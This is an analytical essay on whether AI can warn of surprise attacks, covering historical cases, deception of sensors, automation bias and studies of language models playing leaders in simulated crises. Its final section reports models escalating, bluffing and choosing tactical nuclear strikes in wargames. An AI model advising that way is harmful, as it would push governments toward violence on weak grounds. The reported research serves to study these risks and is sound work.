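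### Four attacks, one of them foreseen

Intelligence warning worked about as well as it can before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American agencies concluded in the autumn of 2021 that President Putin was planning a large invasion. The director of the CIA flew to Moscow in November to warn him against it, and the US government then published much of what it knew, including an alleged Russian plan to fake an attack as a pretext. Britain agreed with the assessment. French military intelligence saw the same troops but thought an invasion was unlikely because it would do Russia too much harm, and President Zelensky asked Ukrainians not to panic.

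Publishing the warning probably made Russian pretexts less believable and helped allies prepare sanctions, but it did not deter the attack. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite reports that AI from the company Rhombus Power also predicted the invasion accurately. These reports are evidence that such systems can work, although American and British intelligence had reached the same conclusion. Washington and Paris disagreed about what risks and losses Putin would accept, and more photographs of troops would not have settled that disagreement.

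On 6 August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia by sending thousands of troops into the Kursk region. Within a week it claimed to control about 1,000 square kilometers. Drones were watching much of the front, but the Ukrainian units could gather near the border as if to defend it, and Kyiv kept the plan from its Western partners. Russian documents that Ukrainian troops reportedly captured contain months-old warnings of such an incursion. If the documents are genuine, Russia was caught out at least partly because it failed to respond to those warnings.

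Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 gave even less visible warning. Ukraine's security service prepared for about a year and a half, then launched 117 drones from trucks parked near the bases. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Software that compared activity at Ukrainian airfields with normal levels would have found nothing, because the weapons were already inside Russia and looked like ordinary freight.

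When Israel attacked Iran less than two weeks later, Iran already knew that Israel had the aircraft and had threatened to use them, and the United States had publicly begun to withdraw embassy staff from the region. But Iran and the United States had planned another round of nuclear talks for 15 June, and Iranian leaders apparently expected no attack before then. Israel struck before the talks and killed many of Iran's top commanders. An air force that is always ready can attack without weeks of visible preparation.

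Machine analysis would have had the best chance of detecting the Russian build-up, which people detected without it. It might have helped at Kursk by picking out a few unusual movements among many ordinary ones. To detect the trucks, Russia would have needed data on freight and rented buildings inside its own territory, and a reason to look there. Iran would have needed to know about a decision in the Israeli cabinet.

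### Brenner's case against the oracle

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that AI will not eliminate surprises of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner 2025) makes the academic case, and *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner 2026) gives a shorter version.

Some of the obstacles concern data. Closed countries such as North Korea remain difficult to spy on, secrecy rules keep agencies from combining what they have, and rivals plant false information. Models also learn from the past. Before the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States flew no U-2s over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about how dangerous the flights were. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had not placed offensive missiles there, since the Soviets had never done anything like it. Brenner thinks a system trained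 only on historical data would tend to make the same error.

This example supports the point about missing data better than the point about machines. The analysts who relied on precedent were human, and the agency's own director, John McCone, had suspected missiles because the Soviets were installing air defenses in Cuba that seemed to be protecting something. A language model can also reason this way if asked what the defenses are for, but it could not have supplied the missing photographs. Satellites would now make a 38-day gap in coverage of an island that size very unlikely, though clouds, camouflage and buildings still hide things from them.

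The harder problem is that machine analysis can show officials evidence but cannot make them accept it. In 1973 Israel's chief of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to play a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they considered it too improbable. Brenner adds that politics is harder to predict than the weather because governments react to each other's forecasts, whereas acting on a weather forecast does not change the weather.

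He also draws on a paradox named after Michael Handel, a scholar of intelligence. The riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects and prepares for it, which makes the attack less risky. Ukraine's drone raid fits this pattern. Driving bombs across Russia to a Siberian air base seemed so unlikely to succeed that Russia left its bombers in the open. Designers can train a system to account for the paradox by giving more weight to improbable attacks. But there are so many of these that warning of them all would produce even more false alarms, and the defender would soon go back to ignoring them.

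The usual reply is that a warning system can be valuable without preventing every surprise attack. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that even a slightly earlier alert can let a government act before an attack. The cases support this. With an hour's notice, Russia could have flown some of its bombers away, and Iranian commanders could have left their homes. In 1973 Israel received a firm warning only hours before the attack and began calling up its reserves that morning. Another day would have put many more soldiers at the front.

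Brenner concedes this. He says that improving prediction by hours and days is valuable, and he favors adopting AI quickly. The remaining disagreement is about how much to expect from it. His argument is convincing against the claim that AI will make surprise attacks impossible, but it gives no reason to think that AI will leave them as common or as damaging as before.

### Hiding and finding

A rival can also use AI to defeat the warning system. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, treats hiding versus finding as one of four contests that AI will change. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report predicts that the fog of war will persist and may thicken. Commanders could use "fog of war machines," AI systems that plan deception. Such a system would direct decoys, generate fake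 radio traffic and time troop movements for the gaps between satellite passes. It might also reveal some real forces to add to the confusion.

Geist and Blumenthal introduced this idea in *Military Deception* (2019), arguing that AI favors the side that is hiding because it knows exactly where its forces are and can measure how they look to every kind of sensor. The side that is searching has to train its software on incomplete data that may include fakes. Software could also make deception routine, whereas it used to depend on a few talented amateurs, such as the British planners who misled Germany about where the Allies would land in 1944.

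The RAND report also points to a mathematical obstacle. Combining data from many sensors to track many objects is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it concerns the worst cases and an intelligence agency can often manage with an approximate answer. Geist and Blumenthal reply that a deceiver could learn to exploit the flaws in approximations. A simpler and stronger argument in the report is that no AI, however intelligent, can analyze information it does not have.

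Armies have begun to train in deception and in detecting it. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops learn to change the way vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an enemy's software. Defense One (2025) reported that in August 2023 a Chinese drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills so that pilots would practice telling them apart. Deception may not require physical decoys. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses generating pictures of rocket launchers that do not exist, and describes fake satellite images as conceivable in the near future.

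Tricks that work in training exercises may not work against a capable opponent. In 2022 RAND examined attacks that hide objects from image-recognition software by exploiting its weaknesses, and found them less dangerous than academic research implied. The attacker has to know a lot about the software, and ordinary camouflage is often cheaper and more effective. Combining different kinds of sensor reduces the risk further, since paint that confuses a camera may not affect radar. An army can hide a few trucks far more easily than the supplies for an invasion of more than 100,000 troops, so AI should make large ground attacks harder to conceal even if small raids still succeed.

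Deception could affect crises even when nobody is planning an attack. Geist and Blumenthal expect a "more jittery world," in which states know they cannot tell what a rival is hiding and doubt even its honest attempts to be open. In the earlier example, with a detection rate of 95 percent, a quiet week lowered the chance of an attack in preparation from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000. If deception cuts the detection rate to 50 percent, a quiet week lowers that chance only to about 1 in 2,000. A state that merely suspects a rival can deceive its sensors would therefore lose most of the reassurance it used to get from seeing nothing.

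## Can machines tell what a rival intends, or only what it has?

A government whose sensors can detect every decoy may still know only what its rival has. A careful count of tanks, aircraft and fuel depots stays roughly right for a while, because a state needs months or years to build many more. Analysts can only infer intentions from what the rival does and says, and a leader can change those intentions overnight without moving any forces.

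Sometimes a rival has no settled intention to discover. A leader may send troops to a border to keep his options open and decide weeks later whether to use them. Or he may plan to attack only if the neighbor's allies stay out, and to withdraw if they send help. Whether he attacks then depends partly on what the observer does next, so even a perfect transcript of the rival's meetings could not show whether an attack will come.

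### How leaders and agencies judge intentions

Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information into what they already believe. They can hardly avoid this, because most evidence about a rival is ambiguous and means little without a theory of what the rival is like. But a leader who thinks a rival is hostile can read a concession as a trick, and so keep believing it despite evidence that should have weakened the belief. Jervis also thought leaders tend to see a rival's behavior as more planned and coordinated than it is. If he was right, collecting more evidence will not always correct a misperception, since people with opposite beliefs can both find support in it.

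In *Knowing the Adversary*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined which evidence leaders and intelligence agencies used to judge a rival's intentions. She compared British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan, drawing on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. According to one theory, observers should look at a rival's military strength. According to another, they should look at actions that a state would be unlikely to take if it were only pretending, such as invading a country or withdrawing from one. Yarhi-Milo found that neither theory described leaders well. Leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions, while the agencies relied mostly on counts of weapons.

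President Carter's advisers drew opposite conclusions from the same events. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant, and did not mention Soviet weapons. Brzezinski came to see Soviet involvement in African wars as part of a larger plan, whereas Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought the Soviets were exploiting opportunities as they arose. When the Soviets invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter decided that they were expansionist, partly because he felt that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had betrayed the understanding they had reached at a summit six months before. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

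The American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions too, but they all argued from the military balance. Those that thought Soviet forces were stronger also expected a more aggressive Soviet policy. Some of the reasoning was circular. Analysts assumed certain intentions to predict what the Soviets would build, then used the prediction to infer intentions. George Tenet, who later headed the CIA, said that intelligence was always "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them."

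Yarhi-Milo did not test who was right, which would require knowing what Hitler or Brezhnev privately believed. Still, the British case shows that both methods can fail. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain, meanwhile, gave weight to his meetings with Hitler and to Hitler's private assurances. Personal impressions served Reagan better. His meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped persuade him that Soviet policy had changed, while even Soviet concessions that required real sacrifices did not persuade his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger.

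There are only three cases, all of Western democracies judging dictatorships. It is also unsurprising that Britain's military chiefs counted weapons, since the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that AI will solve the problem, because software that detects and counts objects strengthens the method agencies already prefer. It could also make an inference from weapons to intentions look more scientific without making it more accurate. It is unclear, too, whether leaders would listen. Yarhi-Milo found no sign in either Cold War case that leaders based their view of Soviet intentions on the agencies' joint estimates. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence director, recalled having to allow for the fact that the president had just met Brezhnev and he never had.

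### One build-up, three explanations

Suppose 100,000 troops gather near a neighbor's border. They might be on exercise, trying to frighten the neighbor into concessions, or preparing to invade. A more precise count would hardly help an analyst tell which, because all three require troops. The evidence in the table would help more.

| Evidence | Exercise | Coercion | Invasion | What AI can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
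| Timing | Units leave on the announced date | Stay extended while talks go on | Stay extended, or units return secretly | Comparison with past exercises |
| Supplies | Enough for a few days | Enough to look convincing | Weeks of ammunition, field hospitals, bridging equipment | Detection in images and freight records |
| Demands | None | Terms the neighbor could accept | None, or terms it could never accept | Comparison of public and private statements |
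| Money | No change | Little change | State funds moved out of foreign banks | Search of financial records |
| Orders | Training schedules | Instructions to wait | Targets, and staff to govern captured towns | Translation and search of intercepted messages |

Rough numbers can illustrate how much different kinds of evidence are worth. Suppose analysts start with a 60 percent chance that a rival is holding an exercise, a 30 percent chance that it is attempting coercion and a 10 percent chance that it is preparing to invade. They then find field hospitals and several weeks' ammunition, which they would expect in 10 percent of exercises, 30 percent of attempts at coercion and 90 percent of invasions. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching figure, then rescaling the results to total 100 percent, gives 25 percent for an exercise and 37.5 percent each for coercion and invasion. The supplies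 make an exercise much less likely, but analysts cannot use them to tell a bluff from a real invasion, because a state that is bluffing has good reason to imitate one.

Now suppose the agency intercepts a message that assigns officers to govern captured towns. If such a message would turn up in 1 percent of exercises, 10 percent of attempts at coercion and 60 percent of invasions, the chance of invasion rises to 85 percent. AI can find the supplies in satellite images with little human help. It can also pick the message out of millions of others and translate it, but only if somebody has collected it. AI cannot sit in on another country's deliberations. Policymakers cannot either, and *AI and expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, points out that agencies recruit human sources for this reason.

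The calculation also assumes that the rival has already decided whether to invade. Its leader may intend to invade only if the neighbor refuses his terms, and in that case coercion and invasion are two stages of one plan. The intercepted message would then be genuine, but the neighbor could still prevent the war.

Optimists reasonably reply that a government can hardly prepare a large war without leaving traces of its purpose. It has to brief commanders, buy medical supplies, protect its money from sanctions and prepare the public. Most of these traces are weak evidence on their own, but language models can compare them all. For example, they can check whether a leader's speeches this month resemble those he gave before earlier exercises or before earlier wars. Private communications are especially valuable, since officials who think nobody is listening have little reason to deceive a foreign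 government. Moving money is also informative, because a bluffing state would rather avoid the cost.

AI might also help leaders counter the biases Jervis described. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, is pessimistic about AI in nuclear decisions but reports a proposal by the scholars Holmes and Wheeler for using it to help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines. A president who shared Brzezinski's view of the Soviets could have asked a model to make Vance's case from the same evidence.

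The optimistic argument is strongest for large operations, which involve thousands of people. American and British agencies, for example, correctly read Russia's intentions before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The argument is weaker when a few people decide in private, or when a rival knows how its speeches are being analyzed and can write them accordingly.

### Prediction and judgment

Even a government that reads a rival correctly must still decide how to respond. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020) defines prediction as filling in missing information from the available data, and judgment as deciding how much different outcomes are worth. Because the two are used together, judgment becomes more valuable as machine learning makes prediction easier. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) adds that war may not offer the good data and clear judgment that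 AI depends on.

Suppose a model estimates a 30 percent chance of invasion. Before calling up the reserves, somebody still has to decide how bad it would be to lose a province, compared with disrupting the economy or provoking a war by mistake. The answer depends on what the country values, so no data set contains it.

Under this distinction, working out what a rival wants counts as prediction, which machines could in principle do, because it means filling in information that everyone outside the rival's government lacks. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that machines will do this well in war, because the data are often unreliable and a clever adversary that learns which problem the machine can solve will change the problem. They place intelligence among the tasks with plentiful data but difficult judgment, so people must keep checking whether the data still fit the situation.

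Language models have since taken over some of that checking. A model in 2026 can explain why a change of government makes old data misleading, or draft a complete assessment. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the CIA recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, and according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), no person helped write it. Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said that its planned AI "coworkers" would not do analysts' thinking for them. He was describing how the CIA plans to use the models, which may be capable of more.

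In War on the Rocks, a planner at U.S. Forces Japan who had used language models in real campaign planning praised their ability to combine material. But the planner said this ability could not settle which of several competing goals should come first, which is more a matter of judgment. A model will rank the goals if asked, but nobody has authorized it to choose on a country's behalf, and officials who disagree about the goals have no reason to accept its ranking. Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction therefore holds up better as a point about responsibility than as one about what machines can do.

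Another obstacle is the lack of correct answers to learn from. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the recent history of AI that deep learning will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. Researchers can easily measure whether a model correctly predicted that troops would cross a border, but it is much harder to check why troops stayed on their own side. Their leader may never have meant to attack, or the neighbor's preparations may have deterred him, and the archives that could settle the question may not open for decades.

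Models may become good at predicting a rival's behavior while remaining unreliable about its motives. But the right response depends on the motive. A show of force may stop a leader who is looking for an easy victory, but it may push one who fears attack into striking first.

### Enemy plans that nobody has made

Language models can also write dozens of detailed plans that a rival might follow. In 2026 this ability prompted a warning about "synthetic foresight." Strategists usually distinguish forecasting, which means using data to estimate how likely an event is, from foresight, which means imagining events, likely or not, so that leaders will be less surprised. A model can describe an imaginary missile attack with a timetable, an animated map and a percentage likelihood. Leaders under pressure may then mistake the imagined attack for a forecast based on data.

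One argument is that AI-enabled intelligence could make a crisis worse in several ways. If the same unlikely disaster keeps appearing in scenarios, planners may start to treat it as normal and prepare for it. A confident label such as "hostile" may replace reasonable doubt about an ambiguous move. And if one side raises its alert level because of a scenario, its rival may do the same, which will seem to confirm the scenario.

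A plausible attack plan written by a model is not in itself evidence that a rival intends to attack, because a capable model could write it equally well whether or not the rival had any such plan. If leaders think there is a 5 percent chance of attack, reading ten of these plans should leave their estimate at 5 percent. But if each plan raises the odds they assign by a fifth, they will put the chance at about 25 percent after reading all ten, although they have learned nothing about the rival.

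Scenarios can still be useful. One about drones launched from trucks would have given Russia a reason to look for them before the 2025 raid on its air bases. Human analysts are often reluctant to predict unlikely events because most such predictions turn out wrong and damage their reputations. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter partly blamed this reluctance for the American failure to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor. Wrong predictions don't damage a model's career, so using one could help correct this, particularly if planners do so well before a crisis and treat its output as a list of things to check.

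The warning about synthetic foresight rests on psychology, past intelligence failures and fictional crises, and it includes no example of a government misled by machine-written scenarios. One of the cases it does use is doubtful. In June 2025 Iran answered American air strikes by attacking an American base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognized the restraint, but an AI system, according to the warning, might have detected only aggression. A simple classifier might well have made that mistake, but a current language model given the context would probably have recognized the restraint too. The general tendency of the scenarios is more worrying, because language models have repeatedly escalated simulated crises.

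The CIA has built a tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Analysts may find it handy for searching a leader's profile. But Yarhi-Milo finds that leaders trust face-to-face impressions more than written estimates, so a conversation with a simulated president could mislead them by feeling like a meeting, even though it contains no information from the real one.

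### Whose idea of deterrence?

A model can also misread a rival because its designers and its training material take one side's concepts for granted. Zatsepina gives the example of deterrence, which in Western usage mainly means threatening to respond so that an enemy will not act. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back," and more readily includes acting first to limit what an opponent can do. Russian doctrine applies it in both peace and war, through diplomacy and information campaigns as well as conventional and nuclear weapons, and deliberately keeps opponents unsure how Russia would retaliate.

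If Russia moves missiles closer to a NATO country during a dispute, its planners may intend to hold NATO back. A system built on the Western concept of deterrence might classify the move as preparation for an attack, since a state that only wanted to deter could have issued a threat and stayed put. Likewise, if NATO sends reinforcements to show that it would respond to an attack, a Russian system might mistake them for the start of active measures against Russia, because in Russian thinking, restraining an opponent can involve such measures.

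People already misjudge rivals' intentions without machines. Western analysts have often assumed that Russia plans to exploit a US shortage of small nuclear weapons, which would leave Washington to choose between a huge response and none. The Russia specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink found no such reasoning in Russian doctrine. In their account, Russian strategists expect the United States to hold back because it has less at stake in a distant regional war. If analysts label past Russian moves according to the mistaken theory and train a model on those labels, the model will repeat the mistake in new cases, and its output may look like independent confirmation of the theory.

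Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and Zatsepina offers no evidence about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. The argument is also less convincing for general language models than for systems trained on one agency's labels. A general model has probably learned from both Russian doctrine and Western studies of it, and an analyst can ask it to interpret the same missile deployment under each concept, which would at least show that the answer depends on the concept.

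Russian military thinkers also have a long-standing interest in "reflexive control," which means shaping what an opponent sees so that his own reasoning leads him to choose what Russia wants. This requires knowing how the opponent interprets information, so correcting a Western model's assumptions about Russia could create a new weakness. If Moscow learned that the corrected model classified certain deployments as restraint, it could use those deployments to hide preparations for an attack.

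## Do leaders trust machine warnings too much?

A mistaken warning does harm only if somebody acts on it. Leaders have often ignored good warnings, as Israel's did in 1973, but they could also accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias. In a crisis, this bias could lead them to strike first on weak evidence that an attack is coming.

### How a weak warning could start a war

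With the payoffs Schelling used, a state does better to attack once it thinks the chance that its rival is about to attack is above 50 percent. In the earlier example, a crisis had already raised that chance to 1 in 20, and an alarm was then 71 percent likely to be correct. But the 71 percent figure assumes that the false alarm rate stays at 2 percent, as in peacetime tests. In a crisis, a nervous rival disperses its aircraft and cancels leave, which looks much like preparing to attack, so the true rate might be 10 percent.

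| What the leader assumes | Chance that an attack is coming | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms are as rare as in the tests (2%) | 71% | Attack |
| False alarms are more common in a crisis (10%) | 33% | Wait |
| The same 10%, but a second report based on the same images counts as independent | 83% | Attack |

The leader in the first row reasons correctly, but from a figure that nobody could check because there are too few real attacks to test a system on. Horowitz makes a similar point about nuclear launch detection software, which designers would have to train on simulated data. If the screen shows only "71 percent," the leader cannot see how much that figure depends on the assumed rate of false alarms. In the last row, a second agency has run its own software on the same satellite images, so its report looks like confirmation but adds no information.

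If the leader then puts his own forces on alert and the rival follows, his warning system counts the rival's alert as new evidence. Each side is partly measuring the other's reactions to its own behavior.

Real leaders would want much better than even odds before starting a war, and they can take smaller precautions first. But a higher threshold gives them only limited protection, because the estimate reaches 98 percent if they count a third report based on the same images as independent evidence.

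### VRYAN and Operation RYAN

The Soviet Union built a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began using the model in 1979 and called it VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack." The fullest public account is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), an originally secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the White House.

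VRYAN held about 40,000 weighted items of data, chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the Soviet economy. The model rated Soviet power on a scale where American power was 100. Its experts considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and 70 comfortable, and 40 was the critical threshold. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the committee that ran the country, reportedly received the results every month.

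The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead, so they treated a falling score as a warning of attack, although the model did not measure American intentions. The model's comparison of strength may have been fairly accurate. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war aims required. But better data would not have corrected the assumption about American intentions. The Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because it put a number on something confusing and almost all of them had trained as engineers.

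The KGB also sent people to look for signs of attack, in a search that became known as Operation RYAN. In May 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war. Unredacted's *From the CIA's "A Cold War Conundrum" by Benjamin Fisher* (2014) describes the orders sent to KGB station chiefs, which listed seven immediate tasks and thirteen for later, including finding out where people might shelter or evacuate to.

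These demands shaped the reports Moscow received. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that stations sent in alarming information they did not believe because Moscow had asked for it. The reports then made Moscow more anxious. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, recalled that he thought the work was a waste of time but did it anyway. A modern system could have the same fault if the people entering its data recorded only hostile signs, since software cannot account for innocent explanations that nobody wrote down.

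In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise to practice its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to the Board, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers in charge saw evidence of unusual Soviet activity but did not respond, and the Board thought this had kept the risk down. The officers acted on instinct, because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might really fear an attack.

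People still dispute how dangerous this was. In 1984 the American intelligence agencies twice concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war and that their warnings about it were propaganda. The Board thought the fear was real and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to. A history published by the CIA (1997) also concluded that genuine fear was a better explanation than disinformation. But in 2020 the historian Simon Miles, using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, argued that RYAN was far from operational during Able Archer and that Soviet bloc observers watched the exercise calmly.

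The Board's account of the model is hard to check because censors removed some of its sources. The account includes a claim that Moscow would have attacked within weeks of the score falling below 40. Yet the Board found no sign that VRYAN was linked to military plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results. So although VRYAN is good evidence that a government can build its fears into a model, it is weak evidence that trusting the model nearly caused a war.

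### Experiments on trust

In September 1983, two months before Able Archer, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction. In 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly indicated that an approaching aircraft was an Iranian airliner, but the crew, under stress, rejected this and shot it down.

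Researchers have turned to experiments because single cases cannot show which error is more common. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested people on a monitoring task, giving some of them a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events when the aid failed to prompt them, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more such errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a warning system could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

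Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in a military setting for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Their 9,000 participants came from the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, and the cities of China and Russia. They had to judge from the shapes of the wings, wing tips and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with parts of each aircraft obscured. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their minds.

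In one of the experiment's nine conditions, people got no advice. In the other eight, they got right or wrong advice from an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those with the most. A leader who has just seen an impressive demonstration of AI might therefore be more likely to trust it too much than one who has never used it or one who knows it well.

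Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was well tested as when it was still in training, but this made almost no difference to the comparison group.

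Military training may explain the gap, but the groups differed in other ways. The cadets took the test in May 2025 and the public in 2022, before chatbots became widely familiar. The cadets also did much better in practice, answering 77 percent correctly against 52 percent for the public. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice. The cadets still made fewer of these errors after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

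Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as aversion to algorithms. This probably overstates distrust, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if the figure included people who didn't switch because their answer was already right.

A cadet identifying aircraft for course credit also faces a very different decision from a president deciding whether to attack. No similar experiment on heads of government appears to exist. Leaders have advisers who can question a warning, but those advisers may be relying on the same system.

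Horowitz suggests that trust in a technology changes over time. At first, people expect more of it than it can do. A military is most likely at this stage to rely on a poor warning system, or to take risks in a crisis because it overestimates how much AI has improved its surveillance. After disappointments or accidents, people trust the technology less than they should, even though it has improved. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. With experience, trust eventually matches performance.

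Too little trust is also dangerous, because officers might ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. But Horowitz thinks a little excess doubt could be useful for detecting missile attacks. He presents the sequence as a simplified model and notes that accidents can set adoption back.

Officials may find the last stage hard to reach with systems that warn of surprise attacks. A pilot learns when to trust the autopilot over thousands of landings, but an official may never see a real surprise attack. Years of use would show how often the system raises false alarms but very little about whether it would detect an attack. Developers also keep replacing the models, and experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.

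### Language models in simulated crises

An official who doubts a warning may ask a language model how to respond. Researchers have studied what these models might advise by having them play national leaders in invented crises.

In the first well-known study, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, all now very old, play games involving eight countries over 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and, in rare cases, to the use of nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback.

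In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate from 0 to 100 whether a leader should invade, using 640 versions of five scenarios. High public support at home added about 26 points to the rating, and a high chance of victory added 23. Heavy civilian deaths and other downsides had smaller effects. The relative effects of these factors were broadly similar in several other models, though the models' average ratings ranged from 2 to 39. If models still give this much weight to the chance of victory, an intelligence estimate that overstates that chance could lead directly to overconfident advice.

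Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to make the models more cautious. They ran a version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each change. Reducing the randomness of its output almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Telling the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate cut it by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but less steeply. The study measured restraint, not good judgment, and a model that always recommends restraint would give bad advice to a country about to be attacked.

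In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action at the same time. The action did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally the program replaced one side's choice with a more violent one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

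At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 used them in only 17 percent of games without a deadline but in every game with one. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but only because the accident rule made its choices more extreme.

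The models forecast each other's moves fairly well until the situation changed. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide a real strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into war. Payne counts Gemini's forecast as a failure to act on a warning sign, but it was better than it looked, because GPT-5.2 had chosen only to warn.

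*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reported a much larger test. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and the share of answers recommending nuclear use was below 2 percent for every model.

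GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but hardly ever recommended them in the benchmark. The different rules of the two studies probably explain much of the difference. Payne's games went on for many turns and always had a winner, so a side that was losing as the deadline approached had little reason to hold back. A real leader would have to live with the consequences after the deadline. The benchmark asked a single question with a fixed list of answers, which left out most of what diplomats do. Neither result shows how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government.

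The benchmark's findings on consistency are more directly relevant to advice. A model's five answers to the same question all agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would get a clear recommendation and a reason for it, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

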